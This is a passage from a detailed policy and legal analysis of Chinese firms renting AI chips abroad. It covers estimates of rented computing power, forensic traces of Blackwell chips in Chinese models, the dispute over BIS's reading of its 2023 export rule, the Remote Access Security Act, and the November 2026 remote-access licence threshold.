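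The rented share fell from over a third in April to a fifth in November because ChinaTalk's total roughly doubled, while its figure for computing power rented by Chinese companies rose only from about 1 million to 1.2 million. If 1.2 million is both a fifth of the total and a third of the frontier-usable part, the total is about 6 million and the frontier-usable part 3.6 million. The table shows IFP's 1.1 million rented H100 equivalents as a share of each of the totals.

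| Denominator | H100 equivalents | 1.1 million as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's total, April 2026 | 2.8 million | 39% |
| IFP's total, October 2026 | 4.6 million | 24% |
| IFP's total without smuggled chips | 3.6 million | 31% |
| IFP's total without rented chips | 3.5 million | 31% |
| ChinaTalk's total, November 2026 (implied) | 6.0 million | 18% |
| ChinaTalk's frontier-usable total, November 2026 (implied) | 3.6 million | 31% |

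King writes that cloud rentals could be boosting China's computing power by over 60 percent. Her figure compares rented computing power with what China has without it. After a 60 percent increase, rented chips would make up 38 percent of the new total, so her figure is closer to ChinaTalk's April estimate than it seems.

Smuggling is the least certain part of the total used to calculate the rented share. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90 percent range from 17,500 to 780,000. Zakaria used this median and ran a similar simulation that gave 312,000 H100 equivalents. The two figures add up to about 450,000, which is still below the median of 660,000 through 2025 in *Geopolitics of AI*, a page collecting the work of the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.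 IFP's 22 percent share for smuggling implies about 1 million. Replacing that figure in IFP's total with the low end of Epoch's range gives a rented share of 28 percent, and using the high end gives 21 percent.

Epoch describes its smuggling estimate of 660,000 as roughly a third of China's total computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million. That is close to Zakaria's figure without remote access, so Epoch's total probably leaves out rentals. If so, Epoch's third for smuggling and ChinaTalk's third for renting are shares of different totals and can't simply be added.

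Some figures for smuggling are assumptions. In earlier work, IFP assumed that China would smuggle 4 percent of planned US chip output in 2026, or 276,000 units, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Epoch has since found some evidence of smuggling in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it covers only one route.

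Uncertainty about Chinese production has little effect on the rented share. The Hudson Institute cites an IFP estimate that Huawei would make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300 equivalents in 2026. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, the low and high estimates differ by about 245,000 H100 equivalents. Adding that to IFP's total would lower the rented share by about one percentage point.

The choice of unit has a larger effect. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, and these count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents. But the H20 has fast memory, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference (running a finished model). Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise IFP's total to about 5.9 million and lower the rented share to 19 percent. H100 equivalents are therefore a better measure of computing power for training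 than for inference.

These shares measure capacity, so a chip in storage counts as much as one in use. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. A company paying rent on chips has a reason to keep them busy. If rented chips ran 60 percent of the time and all others ran 20 percent, rented chips would do about half of China's AI computing with 24 percent of the capacity.

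ChinaTalk also changed its view of what rented chips are good for. In April it doubted that Chinese companies could use them for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centers. A reader commented that delay should not prevent training and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were the more likely obstacle. The objection is a good one, because the heavy traffic during training runs between chips in the same building, and the developer that flew its data to Malaysia on hard drives needed no fast link to Beijing. By November ChinaTalk considered rented clusters especially useful for frontier training, since they are much larger than clusters of Chinese-made chips.

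### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

On 12 November 2026, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue and his research group, Unemployment Labs, reported that six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group carried numerical traces of Blackwell chips. No license to export such chips to any of the four companies is publicly known, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

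The traces date from before training, when a developer fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers that training later adjusts. A generator produces these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the chip divides the work among many parallel threads. The number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, chips in Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, have 132 units, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives DePue's simplified example. With 48 threads, the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 threads the same numbers go to positions 1, 41 and 81.

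Training changes most of the weights, but a few keep their starting values, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for ones that reproduced these unchanged values. When he then ran the same software on real chips, a Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while an H100 reproduced none. The older DeepSeek-V3 matched the H100 instead of the B300. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

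This is strong evidence that someone created the starting weights of V4-Flash on a Blackwell chip. For the other five models, a specially configured AMD chip could have left the same pattern, though DePue considers that very unlikely. Exporting such a chip to China would also require a license. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified the results, but he doesn't name them. By mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

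It is less certain that the chips used to create the starting weights also did the training. Creating those weights is a tiny part of the job, and a developer could do it on one machine and train on another. The report says the traces support "without proving" the inference that Blackwell chips also did the training. The inference is reasonable, since developers normally have little reason to switch machines, but a single borrowed server could in principle have left the same trace.

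The traces also don't show whether chips were rented or smuggled. A B300 runs the same software and produces the same numbers in Johor as in Shanghai, and the weights contain no record of the building, owner or contract. The traces in Moonshot's Kimi K3 match the GB200 or GB300, which fits the White House allegation that Moonshot used GB300s in Thailand, but they would match equally well if the chips had been in China.

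The number of chips also doesn't show whether they were rented or smuggled. DePue estimated that the five largest training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, including 4,500 for Kimi K3, according to the Russian report *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). That is about 30,000 H100 equivalents, or 3 percent of either the rented or the smuggled computing power in IFP's estimate, so either source could have supplied all five runs.

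A company may be renting computing power even if its models show no trace of it. According to Soha, the latest models that DePue examined from Alibaba and Tencent still matched Hopper chips, although both companies reportedly rent large amounts of computing power abroad. They may use rented Blackwell chips for inference or for models they haven't published. They may also rent Hopper chips, which leave the same trace as the H800s that Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023.

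### What outside estimates miss

Researchers can identify large data centers much more easily than they can identify the tenants. Using Epoch's data, ChinaTalk counted about 0.7 million H100 equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are "likely Chinese." Three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas capacity that Epoch links to Chinese tenants. These figures measure capacity, some of which may be unused. If rented computing power stood at 1.2 million H100 equivalents in November and these sites had added 0.7 million since January, the April estimate of 1 million was probably too high, or some of the new capacity was not yet in use.

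This kind of count would miss small rentals spread across ordinary clouds. King attributes about 16 million H100 equivalents to the main US cloud providers. If Chinese tenants rented 1 percent of that through resellers or newly registered companies, they would have another 160,000, which is more than a tenth of ChinaTalk's estimate for all rentals. Researchers can also count a chip twice if they include it in a Malaysian cloud's capacity when its owner has already smuggled it into China.

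Providers' contracts, invoices and usage logs contain some of the missing information. King writes that if providers track how much they rent to Chinese companies, they do not publish the figures or, as far as she knows, share them with the US government. Even complete records from every provider would understate the total, because they would miss tenants who rent through intermediaries.

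## Did US law cover rented computing power before November 2026?

Before the November 2026 rule, law firms generally said that US export controls did not cover renting out controlled chips in third countries. In the preamble to the rule, BIS says that some of these rentals had required a license since November 2023. If so, chip sellers and data centers may have been breaking the law for up to three years while relying on BIS's published advice.

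This holds only if BIS is right that Congress gave it the power to regulate such arrangements and that it used that power in its 2023 rule.

### Computing power as a service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the main statute behind the EAR, lets the president control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) lists these items as commodities, software and technology. A chip is a commodity, but an hour of computing on it doesn't fit easily into any of the three categories.

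According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. An advisory opinion is a written answer to a question about how BIS's rules apply. BIS also took the view that a company letting foreign users run software on a US server was not exporting it, as long as the users couldn't download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

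Freshfields credits this position with the growth of companies that rent chips to customers in countries where the chips themselves could not be shipped without a license.

But the opinions, as the law firms quote them, are about what the provider transfers to the customer. A seller has usually already shipped the chip to the provider's data center abroad, and that shipment is an export or reexport no matter who rents the chip later. BIS could accept that renting is a service and still require the seller to find out who the chip is for. BIS bases its claim about the 2023 rule on this earlier shipment.

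Older rules could also apply to some rentals. According to Freshfields, remote access to controlled technology, meaning technical information, can itself be an export, and Americans who support certain activities may need a license.

### Two readings of "for an entity"

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November 2023. The test covers chips "for an entity" that is a restricted company, and the meaning of "for" is disputed.

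On the narrow reading, a chip is for the company that receives it. The test then covers a Shenzhen company's Singapore subsidiary when it orders chips, but not a Malaysian cloud company, whoever its tenants are. *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (Mondaq, 2023), a summary by lawyers from the day the rule was released, says the rule was meant to stop Chinese and other restricted firms from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. That passage does not mention renting. BIS also asked cloud providers in the 2023 rule how they would identify customers developing large models, which suggests that it was still deciding what to do about them.

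On the broad reading, "for" includes "on behalf of", so if a restricted company gets someone else to buy chips and hold them for its use, the chips are "for" that company even though it never takes delivery. The wording gives some support to this reading, because BIS could have written "to an entity". The 2023 summary also describes one part of the rule as covering chips "to or for" such companies, which would be an odd phrase if the two words meant the same thing.

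It is harder to say how far the broad reading extends. A company that buys chips because one client has promised to rent them for five years has, in an ordinary sense, bought them for that client. But a company that buys chips to rent to many customers hasn't bought them for whichever customer uses them most. Chip rentals include both kinds of arrangement and many in between.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the guidance of May 2026

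In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to export the most advanced chips to any country. It sorted destinations into three groups, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Buyers in 18 allied countries could receive unlimited quantities unless they were restricted companies. BIS would by default deny licenses for arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and for restricted companies anywhere. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

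An exception for small orders let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Large data center companies could apply for a general authorization instead. BIS divided these authorizations into two types, partly because one company may own a data center, another may own the chips, and a third may use the computing power. The authorizations came with conditions on access and security, so the rule would have given BIS some influence over rentals through the companies that owned the hardware. A separate part of the rule controlled model weights.

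Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement (WilmerHale, *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused*, 2025). BIS issued the replacement eighteen months later.

Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) summarizes a policy statement that BIS issued the same day about training AI models for companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. If a cloud provider would use a seller's chips to train models for such a company, BIS now considered this a red flag that the seller should look into, because the models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained models for these customers also risked being added to the Entity List if the models could support those uses.

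This statement is somewhat at odds with the position BIS took later. If a license was already necessary whenever a Chinese company was the main user of a data center, the seller should first have asked how much of the data center that company would use. According to Mondaq, the statement focused on weapons and military intelligence. The two positions are compatible, because the weapons controls also apply to tenants who use a small part of a data center. Still, the policy statement was an obvious place to mention a license requirement for large rentals, and the law firms' summaries report none.

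In 2023, BIS put the headquarters test for the most powerful chips in § 744.23. The Diffusion Rule moved it to § 742.6 as part of the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters could reasonably wonder whether it had also stopped enforcing the test. Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity after May 2025 about parts of the Diffusion Rule that had restated earlier BIS guidance.

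On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the test had applied since November 2023, before the Diffusion Rule existed, and that the decision not to enforce that rule left the test in place.

The one-page guidance does not mention remote access. It discusses restricted companies located abroad, and its opening sentence refers to exports "to" them, although later sentences use "for". It adds that bona fide data center operators whose activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR need not stop using their chips "because of this guidance". That gave operators with Chinese tenants little assurance, because it did not state that renting to those tenants was consistent with the EAR, and BIS reserved the right to change its position.

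### What BIS said in November 2026

Less than six months later, BIS set out the broad reading in the preamble to the November 2026 rule. In the passage that Holland & Knight quotes, BIS says the 2023 control "has never been limited" to shipments in which a restricted company is the recipient or end user. BIS says it also covers exports on behalf of such a company, for example when the company is the direct or indirect purchaser. Another example is a company that uses a data center's chips remotely and is either the only user or the "primary" one, with more than half of the "total compute".

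The second example is the 50 percent test. Take a data center in Malaysia with 1,000 H100s. If a Chinese company uses 600 of them, BIS holds that the chips were for that company and needed a license. If it uses 400, this test doesn't require a license. The size of the data center makes no difference, so a Chinese company that rents all of a 100-chip site meets the test, while one that rents 40,000 chips in a 100,000-chip site does not. The new data center control uses a fixed amount of computing power instead.

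BIS's sentence leaves unclear whether "total compute" means the chips installed or the computing tenants actually do, and over what period to measure it. If two unrelated Chinese companies each use 30 percent of a data center, restricted companies use most of it, but neither is the primary user. Before the chips ship, a seller also has to decide whether it needs a license, when it may not yet know who the tenants will be.

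The test is easiest to defend in a case like INF Tech's in Jakarta, where the tenant had reportedly signed a contract before Indosat bought the racks. It looks much weaker when a cloud company buys chips for the general market and, a year later, a Chinese tenant is using more than half of them.

For the later tenant, BIS can cite the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes "a change in end use or end user" within a foreign country. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* (2026) explains that an item can therefore undergo a transfer without moving. The article discusses Exyte, a German company whose Chinese affiliate had local distributors supply 884 parts, such as flowmeters, to the chipmaker SMIC in Beijing. SMIC was on the Entity List, and BIS held Exyte responsible for causing the transfers. Unlike SMIC, which took delivery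 of the parts, a tenant never receives the chip, so calling the tenant the chip's new end user assumes the point in dispute.

#### Why law firms contest it

Critics mainly object that BIS had told the public something different. Holding a provider liable for a 2024 rental would penalize conduct that the advisory opinions appeared to allow, under a rule that did not expressly say that chips "for an entity" included chips whose computing power the entity rented. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls the position retroactive and mocks the idea that a prohibition nobody had noticed had existed since 2023. BIS would presumably reply that it is explaining an existing rule, not applying a new one retroactively. The strength of that reply depends on whether its reading of "for" is sound.

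Other firms' descriptions of the earlier law mostly agree with the narrow reading. Freshfields wrote in July 2026 that US controls did not generally prohibit data centers from renting to customers who would need a license for the chips. After the rule came out, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) described it as addressing a gap, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) said that Chinese companies had been able to rent capacity abroad. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says more cautiously that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access.

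These firms advise companies that could be liable, so their agreement doesn't settle the matter. The Freshfields article is the most useful of their descriptions because it shows how specialists read the law before BIS announced its position. None of the descriptions distinguishes an ordinary rental from one in which a single restricted company rents most of a data center. A lawyer could agree with the general description and still advise a client that renting out most of a data center this way was risky.

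In its preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its new control "a logical extension of existing controls". A firm writing in the National Law Review says it "breaks new regulatory ground". Both descriptions can be fair, since the control extends an old principle to many rentals that fall short of 50 percent.

A company that sold to or ran such a data center has to decide whether to report itself. BIS says that anyone in violation of the 2023 control should submit a voluntary self-disclosure. Disclosure usually reduces a penalty but does not rule one out. Exyte disclosed its violations and cooperated but still paid $1.5 million, against a maximum of about $5.7 million. A data center that believes the narrow reading would have to either report as a violation something it considers legal or stay silent and risk a heavier penalty if BIS is right.

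### The Remote Access Security Act

While BIS was working out its position, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. An earlier version, introduced in September 2024, stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new one, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025.

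Both bills would amend ECRA by adding remote access to the activities that BIS may control. Neither bill would itself ban any rental. BIS would have to write regulations specifying which items, customers and uses need a license, and could then bring cases against US and foreign companies that broke those regulations.

The House text defines remote access as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item that is located elsewhere and subject to the EAR. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. According to Freshfields, the definition also requires at least negligence about the fact that someone is using the item remotely.

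The Senate text is narrower. It covers foreign persons "of concern" and only items on the Commerce Control List, the part of the EAR that lists items by technical specification. That list includes AI chips but not most ordinary commercial products, which are still subject to the EAR. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) gives examples of the uses the senators had in mind, including surveillance that undermines human rights, offensive cyber operations, and training models to enable weapons of mass destruction or to evade human oversight.

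| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and persons of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Which items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Which services | Any network connection, including cloud services | Infrastructure as a service |

The Senate's list of countries is also much shorter than Group D:5. A company headquartered in Belarus or Venezuela is a restricted company under the EAR but would not be a person of concern under the Senate bill on that basis alone. Neither definition seems to require the chip to be abroad, so the bills could let BIS regulate a Chinese company's rental of chips in Virginia, which the November 2026 rule does not cover.

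#### Infrastructure or platform?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supports the bill but objects to the Senate's definition of a cloud service. Its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* bases this criticism on three categories from the US standards agency NIST. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents machines and runs its own software on them. With platform as a service, the provider also manages much of the software, and the customer brings its data and code. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application.

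The Senate bill covers only the rental of bare machines. A Chinese developer that could no longer rent them could still train a model by sending its data to a managed training service running on the same chips. IAPS recommends that the bill also cover platform services, including any managed service for developing, training, fine-tuning or operating an AI model. This seems sensible, because otherwise whether the law applied would depend on who manages the software, which has little to do with how much computing power the customer gets.

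The House definition appears broad enough to also include software as a service, which could give BIS authority over foreigners' access to American AI models as well as chips. IAPS mentions a letter in which the Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. The letter referred to sending or taking a model out of the United States, and IAPS finds it unclear whether that included using the model over the internet. Anthropic apparently assumed that it did, because it shut down access to the models. Data centers faced much the same question of whether providing a service counts as an export, and the statute gave no clear answer.

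IAPS does not oppose including software services, but warns that an overly broad bill would give the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software. It suggests that Congress explicitly limit any such power.

#### Where the bill stands

In July 2026 Freshfields gave the bill a meaningful chance of passing, either alone or as part of the annual defense authorization act. By 18 November it had not become law, according to WilmerHale. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

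### Does the bill show that BIS lacked the power?

When McCormick introduced the bill, he said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for training models on rented chips. WilmerHale observes that BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the legislation, apparently on the premise that it needed a change in the statute, and considers it notable that BIS then claimed the authority without one. BIS's request suggests that it had at least some doubt about whether it already held the authority, especially since its opinions from 2009 onward had indicated that it did not.

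The bill is limited legal evidence, though, because ECRA dates from 2018 and US courts tend to give little weight to what later legislators say about an older statute, or to bills that fail. Agencies also ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have, since a clear statute is easier to defend in court. IAPS likewise describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority, although it also says that BIS does not interpret its existing authority as covering cloud services.

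The bill also covers more than BIS claimed in November. It would let BIS regulate remote access directly, even for a tenant renting one chip that never left the United States. BIS's reading of the 2023 control covers exports of chips and depends on whom the exporter sent them for. ECRA clearly allows BIS to control exports, and BIS had already made some licenses depend on what happens after export. For instance, its January 2026 rule on certain chip sales to China required the recipient to screen its customers for unauthorized remote use. BIS might therefore have needed the bill to regulate renting itself, but not to refuse a license for chips that someone was buying on a Chinese tenant's behalf. Its claim to authority is weaker where the chips were already in place and only the tenant changed.

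Even if BIS had the authority to prohibit renting out computing power in 2023, companies now deciding whether to disclose past rentals could still argue in their defense that the words "for an entity" did not prohibit them. Passing the Remote Access Security Act would strengthen BIS's authority over future rentals, but it would not settle what those words meant in 2023.

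## What does the November 2026 rule require?

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a US license to send controlled chips to a foreign data center if it knows the data center gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP (about 758 H100s). The requirement is in a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. It also applies to an operator that already has the chips and later starts renting out that much computing power to restricted companies. A separate requirement covers shipments to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, whoever the tenants are.

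In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment, and BIS may still revise it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

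### Which chips and data centers the rule covers

Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists the covered items by Export Control Classification Number, the code BIS gives each entry on its control list. Chips are under 3A090 and computers containing them are under 4A090. Codes ending in ".z" cover products with another main classification, such as encryption equipment, that also reach the performance levels for controlled chips. The section also covers the associated software and technology, but it leaves out high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI chip's processor, even though that memory also has an entry under 3A090.

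Under the EAR's usual *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product can be exempt from US controls if US-origin parts make up only a small share of its value. A reexporter can't rely on that rule if it knows the product will be put to a restricted data center use. Assembling US-origin chips into a server in Mexico therefore doesn't exempt them from § 744.24. BIS also kept an earlier rule for controlled chips made abroad. If such a chip is subject to the EAR, it remains so when built into a foreign server, according to National Law Review.

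The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. The deal between Datasection and its unnamed customer in Japan would fall under § 744.24 if the customer is Tencent, even though Japan is not one of the five countries.

### What 12 million TPP means in hardware

National Law Review used manufacturers' performance figures to convert the threshold into numbers of chips, which BIS did not do. The table gives National Law Review's approximate TPP values and the quantities on either side of the limit.

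| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Most units within the limit | Units that exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 4 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 3 | 4 |

For the H100, 12,000,000 divided by 15,832 is 757.96, so the 758th chip takes the total over the limit. Each GB300 rack adds much more than a single chip, so three racks total 11.7 million and a fourth raises the total to 15.6 million.

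The larger rentals that journalists reported in 2025 were well above the threshold. INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta total 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold. The 300 servers that an unnamed Chinese developer rented in Malaysia would total 38 million TPP if each held eight H100s. By contrast, the single server with eight A100s that the Southern University of Science and Technology rented for four months is well under one percent of the threshold.

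WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer receive more than twice as much computing power each year without a license. But that allowance counted all chips shipped to a buyer, regardless of use, while Section 744.24 counts only the computing power that restricted companies can use, so a data center with no such customers can install 100,000 chips without reaching the threshold. The threshold is also low compared with guidance from May 2025, in which BIS told exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. Exceeding the new threshold takes 95 eight-chip H100 servers, which at roughly 10 kilowatts each would use about one megawatt before cooling.

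### Adding up tenants and sites

According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the access that all restricted companies have at a data center. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s there, together they exceed the threshold. The word "access" suggests that chips reserved for a tenant count even when idle. The length of the rental makes no difference, so renting 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold.

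BIS also adds up access across "linked data centers". Separate sites count as linked if their networks let them share resources and balance workloads as one system, even if the only link is digital. An operator can't avoid the limit by putting 500 chips for Chinese customers in one building and 500 in another if it runs both as a single pool. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest. It also recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity.

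Whether data centers count as linked matters most to large clouds, which often connect many sites. If all of a provider's foreign data centers count as linked, 95 Chinese customers with one eight-chip H100 server each would together exceed the threshold, although none of them could train a large model alone. The calculation is much easier for a neocloud that leases one building to one tenant.

### What could a company train within the limit?

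DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, a model it released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by one chip. It used H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A company with 757 H800s could do the same amount of work in about 153 days:

2,788,000 ÷ (757 × 24) ≈ 153

Training would take about eight weeks on 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments, so developing a comparable model from scratch on 757 chips would take longer than five months. Still, without triggering § 744.24, a restricted company could rent enough chips to train a model that would have been among the best openly available at the end of 2024.

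The TPP formula also gives an estimate that doesn't depend on any particular model. Dividing 12 million by a bit length of 16 gives a peak speed of 750,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Training runs usually run well below peak speed. At 40 percent of the peak, a year of computing comes to about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the 10²⁵ training operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

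Recent models need much more. Will DePue estimates that Moonshot used 4,500 Blackwell chips for Kimi K3, which amounts to 160 million to 240 million TPP, depending on whether the chips were B200s or B300s. A company at the limit would need 14 to 20 times as long for the same run, and its competitors would probably have moved on to newer models by the time it finished. The limit is much less restrictive for work that needs fewer chips, such as adapting a finished model to a new task or testing ideas on small models.

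### What a supplier must find out about tenants

A supplier needs a license under § 744.24 only if, at the time of the sale, it has "knowledge", in the EAR's broad sense, of the restricted use. Note 3 to the section specifies what information suppliers must collect, rather than leaving them to decide how thoroughly to check.

Suppose a Californian server maker wants to sell 2,000 B300s to a data center in Japan. The data center must check its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The server maker must obtain enough information about those checks to show BIS that it lacked knowledge. National Law Review describes this as diligence "two layers deep", because the seller must know its customer's customers.

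If a data center refuses to cooperate, the supplier may have to get a license or give up the sale. According to the text quoted by National Law Review, "declining or being unable to provide" sufficient information is a red flag, and the supplier is then presumed to have knowledge. The supplier can try to resolve the red flag by other means, but if it can't, it needs a license to go ahead, even if the data center had a good reason to refuse. The same would apply if Datasection turned down a chip supplier's request by citing its confidentiality obligations, as it has done in public.

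The presumption gives suppliers a much stronger reason to ask data centers about their customers, but it does less to stop a data center from giving a misleading answer. For example, the data center that asked the unnamed Chinese developer to contract through a Malaysian company could have given its supplier a complete customer file naming that company. The check on indirect ownership should have revealed the offshore holding company behind the Malaysian company, but someone would still have had to find out who owned the holding company.

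#### Ownership and control

The license requirement applies only to restricted companies, but the customer checks must also cover ownership and control by people in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS explains in the preamble that this is to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs.

Holland & Knight thinks the note may widen the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day describes the license requirement itself as covering companies that people or entities in D:5 countries own or control, which is broader than the wording the other firms quote. It is therefore unclear whether a tenant would need a license if a Chinese fund held only a minority stake in it but controlled its decisions. This matters for companies like Megaspeed, which had no Chinese shareholders, according to Nvidia, but whose directors reportedly lived mostly in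 China.

#### Tenants that work for someone else

BIS also counts some computing power that restricted companies never use directly. The preamble, as Holland & Knight quotes it, covers a data center that rents to an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, helps train them, or provides models to it. If a Singapore software company rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for a bank headquartered in Shenzhen, the computing power counts as being for the bank. The server maker then has to extend its due diligence to the customers of the data center's customers.

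"Providing models" could cover many businesses. For example, a French company might run a chatbot on 5,000 rented H100s in Norway and sell subscriptions to a few Chinese companies. If all 5,000 chips count because the company provides models to restricted companies, its data center exceeds the limit several times over. If BIS counts only the computing power that serves the Chinese subscribers, the total is probably a handful of chips. The second reading fits the threshold better, since the threshold measures access provided "to or for" restricted companies. But neither the threshold nor the quoted passage of the preamble specifies how to divide up a shared service, and the preamble explains the regulation but is not part of it.

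### Chips that are already installed

The supplier's knowledge matters at the time of the sale, but a data center can take on new tenants afterward. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer. If a data center in Japan rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company and later agrees to rent it another 300, the operator would need a license before providing the additional chips. WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centers run by US-headquartered companies.

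To make sure operators know about this, BIS requires a notice with every shipment of covered items made without a license. The supplier must tell the recipient that providing restricted companies with more than 12 million aggregate TPP would require a license, that whoever does so must obtain it, and that the recipient must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. The supplier must also keep a record of the notice. An operator that received the notice would find it hard to argue later that it thought renting was unregulated. Legal 500 adds that foreign companies involved in evasion may be placed on the Entity List or temporarily banned from receiving US exports.

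Operators that were providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant" here, but WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million threshold.

WilmerHale also points out that BIS did not identify the prohibition that such a license would lift. If the chips arrived in 2025 and the Chinese tenant moved in that year, nobody has exported the chips or changed their use since the rule took effect. Unless BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 rule applies, it is hard to say what prohibition the operator would be violating on 18 February.

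The threat of losing future supplies may still get operators to apply. An operator that plans to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips has a strong reason to do so, while one that has all the chips it needs has less to lose. But by applying, an operator also tells BIS who its tenant is and how much the tenant rents. If the tenant uses more than half of the data center, the operator may be reporting what BIS considers an existing violation.

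The rule also lets shipments that were already on their way when it came out proceed under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

### The exception for recommender systems

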